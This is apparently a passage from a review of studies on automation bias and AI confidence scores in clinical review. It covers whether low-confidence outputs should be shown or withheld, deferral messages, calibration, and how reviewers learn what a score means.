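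The *Protocol for a core outcome set for pharmacological treatments in hospitalised patients* accepts automated extraction from research papers if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is at most 8%. Two people check at least 200 random items, which gives a margin of about three percentage points around an error rate of 5%. The protocol puts the chance of passing at 80% when the true error rate is 5%, but that is too optimistic for 200 items. Ten errors would put the upper end at 8.02%, so the tool can make at most nine, which would happen only about 45% of the time at a true rate of 5%. A designer who wants a good tool to pass such a test needs a larger sample or a looser limit.

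Even a well-chosen cutoff can stop working. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that their guarantee no longer holds if the scanner, the patient mix or the style of question changes, and that the site must then label new cases and certify again. *ClinGuard* monitors how often clinicians override the system. If overrides are too frequent, it tests a looser cutoff in the background and adopts it only after clinicians have reviewed the results.

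*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a cutoff that adjusts itself. The system sends a case to a clinician if its uncertainty is above a cutoff *θ*, and updates *θ* after each such case:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.001\,(1-2m)$$

Here *m* is 1 if the clinician changed the decision and 0 if not. An accepted decision raises the cutoff *θ*, so the system asks for help less often, and a changed decision lowers it. The two steps are the same size, so *θ* settles only where clinicians change half of the decisions they see. The system would then ask for help far too rarely when errors are serious. If preventing an error is worth the work of 20 reviews, a case is worth reviewing even when the chance of an error is 1 in 20. Making the step after a changed decision larger than the step after an accepted one would correct this, but a clinician who accepts wrong decisions in a hurry would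 still raise *θ*.

The update also uses only cases that a clinician reviewed, so if the model starts making confident mistakes, they pass the cutoff and nobody records them. To detect them, a clinic has to check a random sample of the answers that passed. If 15% of those answers are wrong, a monthly sample of 50 measures the error rate with a standard error of five percentage points, so a rise to 20% could easily go unnoticed for several months.

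## What happens when uncertain outputs are withheld or shown

A cutoff determines which answers count as doubtful, but not whether reviewers should see them. In the invented smoking-status example, 300 answers have recalibrated scores below 0.7. Showing them gives reviewers 120 wrong answers, and withholding all 300 deprives reviewers of 180 right ones. Which does more harm depends on how reviewers behave in each case. Several research groups have studied this, mostly with image classifiers and risk models rather than language models.

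### The case for each side

When a system withholds an uncertain finding, reviewers may think there was nothing to find. Withholding also loses correct answers. If the emergency-diagnosis system that Bao and colleagues tested had withheld every diagnosis with a confidence below 0.70, it would have withheld about three correct diagnoses for each wrong one.

Another, weaker argument for showing uncertain answers is that nobody can audit errors that nobody sees. The system can store an answer without showing it to the reviewer, and staff can later compare it with the reviewer's own decision. Because the hidden answer could not have influenced that decision, the comparison is a cleaner test of the model than counting how often reviewers accept answers they have seen, but someone has to carry it out.

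The main argument for withholding uncertain outputs is that showing them can lead to automation bias. A reviewer who would have found "quit? per wife" unclear may settle on "former smoker" because that answer is already on the screen. Checking suggestions also takes time.

### How strongly a wrong answer pulls reviewers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing a language model's answers affected physicians' own. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response of a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with the sources it cited, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

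The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the system's answer. Their judgments were closely related to how they used it.

| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, system right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, system wrong: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

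Wrong answers without apparent support did little harm because physicians mostly rejected them. Withholding every answer whose sources did not appear to support it would have prevented at most two of the 17 harmful changes in the table and lost 17 of the 110 corrections. Withholding therefore helps little if it hides only answers that reviewers already distrust. To be more useful, a confidence score would have to be low for wrong answers that look convincing, but this experiment did not include a confidence score.

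Having an answer available can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could ask an AI for advice were less willing to leave a question unanswered, even when the AI was set up to give only wrong answers. Financial stakes did not restore their caution, and AI advice nearly doubled their reported confidence. When a note is ambiguous, "unknown" may be the right entry, and a visible guess could make a reviewer less likely to choose it.

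A low confidence score beside an answer may not be enough to stop reviewers from relying on it when it is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians checked knee MRI scans from 200 patients for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an image-reading model's diagnoses and once without. The displayed confidence was the model's measured accuracy on earlier scans with similar output, and a colour marked the level of certainty. The researchers had also warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence diagnoses.

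The model raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But where the displayed confidence was 25%, they did worse with the model than without it. A clinician who took 25% confidence in a yes-or-no diagnosis literally would have favored the opposite diagnosis, since it would be more likely. Across 8,000 readings, clinicians corrected 833 errors after seeing a right diagnosis from the model and were misled by a wrong one 132 times. Those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all denied that the model had misled them.

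### Telling people that the model has deferred

A system that withholds an answer can tell the reviewer that it has done so. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of this message on 198 people recruited online. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Some animals were distant or well camouflaged. A set of image classifiers had already scored the photographs, and a rule referred those with scores in an uncertain middle range to people.

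Each participant judged 80 of these difficult photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers reported exact averages for the first two conditions below. The averages for the other two follow from the combined averages they gave.

| Message shown with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56.5% |
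| Both | About 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred helped them, but also showing them its prediction cancelled most of the benefit. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led participants to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. The researchers did not record how long participants spent on each photograph, so this explanation is untested.

The evidence for why the predictions hurt is better. The participants and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, participants correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. So people often already agreed with the model's correct predictions, but were close to guessing on the photographs where it was wrong. They also followed the model more when they were unsure. Seeing a prediction without the deferral message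 raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong.

These two effects allow a rough calculation of when a doubtful prediction is worth showing. If *p* is the chance that it is right, showing it helps on average when

$$5.1\,p>8.7\,(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>0.63$$

The researchers picked photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Across all the photographs referred to people, the model was right 57.7% of the time. Showing its predictions for all of those photographs would still have lowered accuracy, but by less than one percentage point instead of nearly two.

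The 63% applies only to these photographs and participants. Someone who notices an animal in the grass has little to gain from a model, whereas a clinician may gain a lot from a model that has processed 200 pages of notes. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when told that the model had deferred, but their results differed in other ways. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern to hold for every dataset, task or level of expertise. A clinic could repeat the calculation after measuring how much right answers help its reviewers and how much wrong ones hurt them.

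### Withholding one finding among several

There was only one question per photograph, so the model either gave its answer or withheld it. A clinical system usually reports several findings about a patient and may withhold only some of them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine.

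Each clinician read nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. For each case, the clinicians decided separately whether to give each of the standard treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

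All the clinicians read the first three cases without AI. For the remaining six, 125 saw a score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and 134 saw some of the scores replaced by a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The scores came from a conventional model trained on X-rays and patient data. They indicated how likely the disease was, not how likely the prediction was to be right. The researchers rescaled them so that 50 always separated negative from positive predictions.

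The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which a real system cannot do. From 135 predictions for 45 patients, they selected 28 to withhold, which were right about 10% of the time. The other 107 averaged 91% accuracy and stayed visible in both groups. That average implies that about ten visible predictions were wrong, although the paper's main text states that the rule withheld every wrong one.

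The results below cover the 28 selected predictions.

| Clinicians' decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease who got the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease who did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. These rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

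Compared with showing wrong predictions, however, withholding them made missed treatments no worse: the two rates were 42% and 41%. The rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% is also uncertain, because the researchers tested each group only against the cases without AI, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. (The accuracy and error rates come from separate statistical models, which is probably why they don't fit together exactly.)

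Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. First, clinicians may have taken the deferral message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. Before continuing, they had to pass a check by choosing the statement that the model might or might not believe the disease was present, but they may not have kept this in mind afterwards. Second, the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily than those without.

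Both explanations suggest that clinicians should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments, but the rate was 41%, compared with 40% without AI. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either explanation. Clinicians always read the cases without AI first, so they may also have missed more treatments later because they were tired or hurried, regardless of what the screen showed. A third group reading all nine cases without AI would have tested this.

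Experience with clinical decision support may help clinicians when an AI's predictions are withheld. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% with predictions withheld, compared with a rise from 30% to 43% among the other 181. However, the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

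A form with three of its 18 extracted fields withheld is more like these cases than like the animal photographs, because the reviewer has to remember the missing items while looking at the visible ones. Labelling the withheld fields may not be enough to prevent oversights, since the deferral message in this experiment was clearly visible and did not bring missed treatments back to the level without AI.

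### What simulations assume about clinicians

Many researchers estimate the benefit of withholding uncertain outputs without testing it with people. They collect people's decisions with and without a model, then assume that a clinician whose model withholds an answer would decide exactly as if there were no model.

Wang and colleagues simulated withholding uncertain outputs for the knee scans. The model's output ran from 0 for an intact ligament to 1 for a tear. Their statistical analysis predicted that outputs between about 0.10 and 0.88 would mislead clinicians more often than correct them. Sixteen of the 200 scans fell in this range, and for these the researchers replaced each clinician's reading with the one made without the model.

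| Outcome over 8,000 readings | All diagnoses shown | Diagnoses for 16 scans withheld (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' errors corrected by the model | 833 | 806 |
| Clinicians misled by the model | 132 | 77 |
| All errors remaining | 290 | 265 |

The number of misled readings fell by 41.7%, the figure in the paper's abstract, but total errors fell by only 8.6%. That is 25 fewer errors in 640 readings of the 16 scans, so accuracy on those scans rose by 3.9 percentage points. The gain would disappear if clinicians did four points worse after learning that the model had withheld its diagnosis. In the respiratory-failure experiment, accuracy with predictions withheld was seven points lower than without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The simulated gain is probably also too high because Wang and colleagues chose the range and estimated its benefit on the same readings.

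Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, ran a larger simulation at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, using emergency-department records from Vanderbilt and a Boston hospital. A conventional machine-learning model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A second model, called an auditor, withheld predictions it judged likely to be wrong or uncertain.

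The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, and two rules determined how the simulated clinicians would respond to the model:

- They always accepted a visible prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For other patients, they accepted it 20% of the time.
- They accepted a prediction only if it meant that the patient was at higher risk than they had thought.

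When the auditor withheld a prediction, the clinician's original decision stood. In the results below, AUROC measures how well the final decisions separated patients with bad outcomes from the rest, not how well a confidence score predicts errors.

| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinician alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Best of three withholding methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
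| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The paper's abstract reports that when the model outperformed clinicians, withholding uncertain predictions gave better results than clinicians achieved alone. This is true of the triage results, but showing every prediction did better still. At discharge, where clinicians outperformed the model, withholding prevented most of the damage from bad predictions, but it beat clinicians working alone only at Vanderbilt. When Brown and colleagues substituted an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, showing every prediction beat withholding in all four comparisons.

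The argument for withholding uncertain outputs is strongest when the model performs worse than its users on the cases where it reports low confidence. A model can do worse than clinicians on these cases even if it does better overall, so the comparison needs to cover them specifically.

Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and got broadly similar results. But under their second rule, simulated clinicians never lower their estimate of a patient's risk because of what the model shows or withholds. The simulation therefore cannot show the main harm that Jabbour and colleagues found, which is missed treatment. A low prediction, or none at all, can falsely reassure real clinicians.

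Withholding can also affect groups of patients unequally. If a model performs worse for one group, an auditor may withhold more of that group's predictions, so the model helps those patients less. This did not happen in the simulation, where withholding predictions from the realistic model often made error rates more equal across race, age and sex than showing every prediction did.

### Time, effort and trust

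Withholding does not clearly save reviewers time. In the knee study, showing the model's diagnoses shortened the average reading from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. Nearly all of this reduction came from less experienced clinicians; specialists took 8.8 seconds without the model and 8.4 with it. Some of the time saved may reflect less careful reading. In the respiratory-failure study, clinicians took a median of 20 minutes to complete the survey when some predictions were withheld and 19 when all were shown. They also rated the cases with withheld predictions as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when they saw every prediction (1.20) or worked without AI (1.17).

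Long documents may be different, since checking one extracted fact can require finding and reading a page of notes. Even then, withholding saves time only if the reviewer doesn't need the fact. A clinician who has to know whether the patient smokes will search for the answer either way, and a doubtful suggestion with its source sentence may shorten the search.

Weighing each suggestion against one's own judgment takes effort, however, and people differ in how they respond when spared that effort. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice. One group got advice on every decision. The other got advice on only some decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random when the AI abstained and kept the advice equally good in both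 groups, so any difference between the groups came from the abstentions.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained, while those who did not tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own opinion, which the abstentions seemed to reduce for the self-rated experts. This suggests that a specialist might welcome a system that sometimes withholds its advice, while a junior doctor might feel abandoned by it. But the participants did not have to be professionals, and their mistakes harmed no one.

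Brown and colleagues also worry that if clinicians learn that the system hides its doubtful predictions, they may assume that every visible one is right and stop checking. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, looked for a similar effect in 599 people who rated an AI system's answers to general questions. Participants who saw a system that sometimes refused to answer rated its answers no more accurate than did those who saw one that always answered.

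The participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare. A hospital should not judge a withholding rule by user satisfaction alone, because users may prefer wrong answers to refusals.

### Handing over the case with guidance

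Guided deferral is a compromise between showing and withholding. The system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person, with the model's assessment and reasons. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built such a system by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter language model to read spinal MRI reports and classify whether a particular kind of narrowing was present at each level of the lower spine. The model gives a probability that the narrowing is present, along with the best reason for and the best reason against.

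The system does not rely on the written probability to decide which cases to hand over. A small separate classifier reads the language model's internal activations and produces its own probability *p*, which the system converts into a confidence:

$$\text{confidence}=2\,\lvert p-0.5\rvert$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and a probability of 0 or 1 gives a confidence of 1. The system hands over the cases with the lowest confidence. The separate classifier was better calibrated than the written probability, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.27.

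In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. They first answered from the report alone, and saw the model's guidance only when their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer. All 20 were more accurate after seeing the guidance, and on average they also outperformed the model. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply deferring to it.

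This result is encouraging for showing doubtful output, because the model was least certain about these cases. But the study did not isolate the effect of the guidance. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who learned that the model disagreed with them could infer its answer. Some of the improvement may have come from that, or from a second chance to read the report. A comparison group that learned only of the disagreement would show how much the written reasons added.

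The procedure also does not correct shared mistakes, because no guidance appears when the participant and the model make the same error. People and the model often erred on the same animal photographs, and a confusing sentence in a report could similarly mislead both. Asking for an answer first lets the reviewer form an opinion before the model can influence it, but someone has to read every doubtful case in full.

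### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether reviewers do better when they see a low-confidence output, such as a smoking status of "former smoker (0.55)", or when the system withholds it.

| Study | What chose the doubtful cases | Who made decisions with outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | An image model's score | 198 members of the public |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The known diagnosis | 134 clinicians |
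| Wang and colleagues | A range of scores in which the model often misled clinicians | Nobody; simulated |
| Brown and colleagues | A second model | Nobody; simulated |
| Strong and colleagues | A classifier reading a language model's activations | 20 researchers, for their first answers only |

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned reviewers either to see the outputs for which a language model reported low confidence or to have them withheld. Developers usually evaluate the model alone. Bao and colleagues, for example, measured the accuracy of the diagnoses that their system would keep without review. A hospital can't infer from high accuracy on those diagnoses how well its clinicians will handle the cases passed to them.

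The respiratory-failure experiment doesn't show how well withholding answers based on self-reported confidence would work, because the researchers withheld predictions that were wrong about 90% of the time. Self-reported confidence is much worse at singling out errors. In the worked example, 60% of the answers below the cutoff are right, so withholding them would remove fewer errors and many more useful answers. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiment, and reviewers might still misinterpret the missing answers.

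A suitable trial would use the same notes and model outputs throughout, with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. One group would see low-scored answers with their scores, another would see a notice that the system had withheld an answer, and a third would work without AI. Brown and colleagues call for a clinical trial with three similar groups. Researchers would need to report missed findings separately from false ones, since overall accuracy can hide a change in one of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 60% accuracy, they would need about 1,500 independent decisions on doubtful cases in each group, and more if each reviewer contributes several.

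## How reviewers read a confidence number

A confidence score helps only if it changes what the reviewer does next. Researchers have tested whether it does in experiments with pharmacists, pathologists and members of the public. Some experiments used language models, but most used image classifiers or invented AI advice.

### How a score can help or harm a review

Most simply, a confidence score helps reviewers choose what to check when time is limited. In the invented smoking-status example, a reviewer who checks 100 of the 1,000 extractions at random will see about 22 errors, while one who starts with the lowest scores will see 50. A low score may also prompt a reviewer to read the note and form an opinion before accepting the answer. Over time, reviewers who find out which answers were wrong can learn where the model fails, for instance that a score of 0.8 is unreliable for dates but good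 enough for smoking status.

The same score can make a review worse, because high scores reassure reviewers and 105 of the 225 errors in the example have the highest score, 0.95. Flagging some answers has a similar effect, because it suggests that the others need no checking.

Suppose reviewers read every answer without flags and catch 60% of the 225 errors, or 135. The system then flags the 300 answers with recalibrated scores below 0.7, and reviewers catch 90% of the 120 errors among those, or 108. To match the earlier total, they must also catch 27 of the 105 errors among the unflagged answers, about one in four. If they stop reading unflagged answers, they catch 27 fewer errors than they did without flags.

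No one seems to have directly measured how often clinicians skip checking a language model's unflagged answers, but people are known to become less vigilant after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

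AI output can also reassure reviewers without changing their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings, but their confidence changed in 19.2% and usually rose. Some of that increase may come from reading the same image twice, since no group did a second reading without AI.

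### Learning what a score means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score. They told 200 people recruited online that an AI was judging which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw the animation, the AI's answer and its confidence to the nearest 10%, then judged whether the AI was right. They learned immediately whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent each time it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by working out what the score meant.

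The AI was right half the time for everyone. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of score. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Kind of score | Typical score when the AI was right | Typical score when it was wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
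| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to handle an overconfident score just as well as a standard one. At first they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the last ten rounds they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people did not learn it, meaning their accuracy over the last 20 rounds was 60% or lower, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the score instead of reading it in reverse. Real models can also produce reversed scores. Frontier models judging an author's age were sometimes more confident when they were wrong.

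Li and Steyvers describe each participant's beliefs with two numbers. If *c* is the confidence the AI reports and *v* is the participant's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in the AI at every score. The slope *w* is sensitivity, which is how strongly belief responds to the score. Someone who took every score literally would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Participants started with an average *b* of about 0.60 and an average *w* of about 0.69, so they treated a reported 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right.

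With the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to about 2.8. Participants had first treated a reported 60% as about 71%, but now treated it as about 32%. For a reported 80%, the figure rose from about 83% to 88%. Given how the researchers generated the scores, the true figures were about 1% and 95%, so participants had moved in the right direction but not far enough.

The model of learning is equally simple. After each round, the participant compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) with the estimate *v* and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

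$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right. A confident mistake produces a large surprise. With the overconfident AI, participants also adjusted their baseline trust faster after mistakes (a learning rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29).

Both updates need the outcome *g*, which a clinic often can't supply. A reviewer who accepts "former smoker" at 0.95 may never find out that it was wrong. One who opens the note only when the score is low will learn how reliable low scores are, but nothing about high ones. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback. A clinic that already checks a random sample of answers to monitor its cutoff could share the results with reviewers, which would give them some of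 the feedback the participants had.

The scores in the experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones far better than most real scores do. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the distributions imply an AUROC above 0.99. On medical exam questions, stated confidence mostly had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7.

Reviewers gain less from learning what a score means when the score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the smoking example, where the AUROC is 0.66, even the answers scored 0.60 are right half the time. A reviewer who knew exactly what each score meant but couldn't open the notes could do no better than accept every answer and be right 77.5% of the time. Knowing what the scores mean would help only in choosing which notes to open.

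### Scores that are too high or too low

People don't easily notice that a confidence score is wrong when they get no feedback. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 126 people identified photographs as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

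The researchers repeated the experiment, but this time they told each group of participants in advance whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. "Gain" in the table is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's suggestions.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration | Suggestions adopted | Gain | Recognised it, with support | Adopted, with support | Gain, with support |
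|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | – | 57% | 11.9 | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Support helped most people recognise the problem, but it did not significantly raise their gains. People who learned that the AI was overconfident trusted both its scores and its answers less, although the answers were as good as before. They avoided some of its mistakes but rejected more of its correct suggestions.

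Participants in the dot experiment overcame the same fault, probably because they had 50 rounds of feedback and a score that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Participants in the photograph experiment had ten practice rounds and scores that stayed within 15 points of the average. The lesson for a hospital is to recalibrate the scores before showing them, because warning reviewers that the scores run high may do little good.

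Reviewers may not notice better calibration. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Isotonic regression lowered the forecasts' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but participants reported no more trust in the calibrated forecasts than in the original ones.

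Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, from behavioral economics, describes this with a weighting function:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *w*(*p*) is the weight people give it, which is a different *w* from the slope above. With *γ* = 0.71, the value used in the study, people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. To compensate, the researchers raised high probabilities and lowered small ones before showing them. Participants' decisions then followed the forecasts more closely than with any other version, both for rain and in a second experiment on loans.

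But reviewers who follow a model more closely don't necessarily make better decisions. If a hospital displays 0.90 for answers that are right 80% of the time, it will mislead any reviewer who takes the number literally. Evidence is mixed on whether deliberately overstating confidence helps. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence improved people's final decisions, but in the photograph experiment it made them worse.

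### Decisions with and without a score

Later studies repeated much of what two older experiments with predictive models had found. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that people shown confidence scores accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but did not make better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that this was because people also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. In 2022, Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence influenced whether people believed an answer, but that the accuracy they had seen from the model had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

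The closest test with clinicians is a randomised trial of 30 pharmacists, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). The pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. An image-recognition model advised them on 100 of the bottles. Half the pharmacists saw only its advice, and the other half also saw a chart of 50 predicted probabilities, which were more spread out when the model was less certain.

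Each group of 15 made 1,500 decisions with AI advice. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of errors:

| Pills in the bottle | AI's advice | Decisions per group | Errors, uncertainty shown | Errors, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 330 | 13 | 27 |
| Wrong | Accept | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| Right | Accept | 900 | 53 | 7 |
| Right | Reject | 240 | 33 | 45 |
| All | | 1,500 | 104 | 86 |

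Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve bottles containing the wrong medication. Pharmacists rejected 83.3% of these bottles when they saw the uncertainty and 76.7% when they saw only the advice, a difference of two decisions out of 30.

The larger effect was general caution. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty let through 16 fewer wrong bottles but rejected 34 more right ones. This could be a good trade, since a wrong drug does more harm than a second check, but 24% of the bottles in the trial contained the wrong pills, compared with about 1.5% of real prescriptions. At the real error rate, and if the AI's advice were always right, the trial's percentages would mean about 50 extra rejections of correct bottles and less than one extra error caught per 1,000 bottles. With only 15 pharmacists in each group, a few unusually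 cautious people could also have produced much of the difference.

Eye-tracking data, apparently from the same trial, offer some support for the idea that doubt prompts an independent look. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that pharmacists looked longer at the original pill images when they saw the model's uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the shorter decision times that Lester and colleagues report for the same display in three of the four situations.

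A clear warning does not always change a diagnosis. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies twice, once with an image model's diagnosis and once without. The screen showed the model's confidence as a percentage and as a label, "high" or "low". With the model, the pathologists' accuracy on invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7%.

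In 19 readings, the pathologist and the model both missed a cancer. These readings involved only six slides, all with low model confidence. In five of them, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the model. The less experienced pathologists tended to accept the model's most seriously wrong diagnoses. The pathologists also overruled the model in 15 readings where it had correctly identified cancer, including 12 where its confidence was high. No group saw the model's diagnoses without the confidence scores, so the scores may still have prevented other mistakes.

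Smaller studies give similarly weak support for showing a score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's predictions and uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells, and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 75 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Showing a percentage for facial similarity alongside the AI's verdict raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and all of the benefit came when the verdict was right.

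Reviewers may also check less carefully when they are shown a model's uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed outlines of diseased tissue that a model had drawn on MRI scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians still noticed bad outlines, which trust ratings and review times don't measure.

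Experience seems to protect reviewers from following wrong outputs more reliably than a score does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed 20 radiology residents a language model's estimates of breast cancer risk. Advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of following a wrong estimate than beginners did. Beginners' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for advanced residents.

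### Percentages, grades, words, marked passages and source links

A percentage is only one way to express doubt about the answer "former smoker".

| Form | What the reviewer sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
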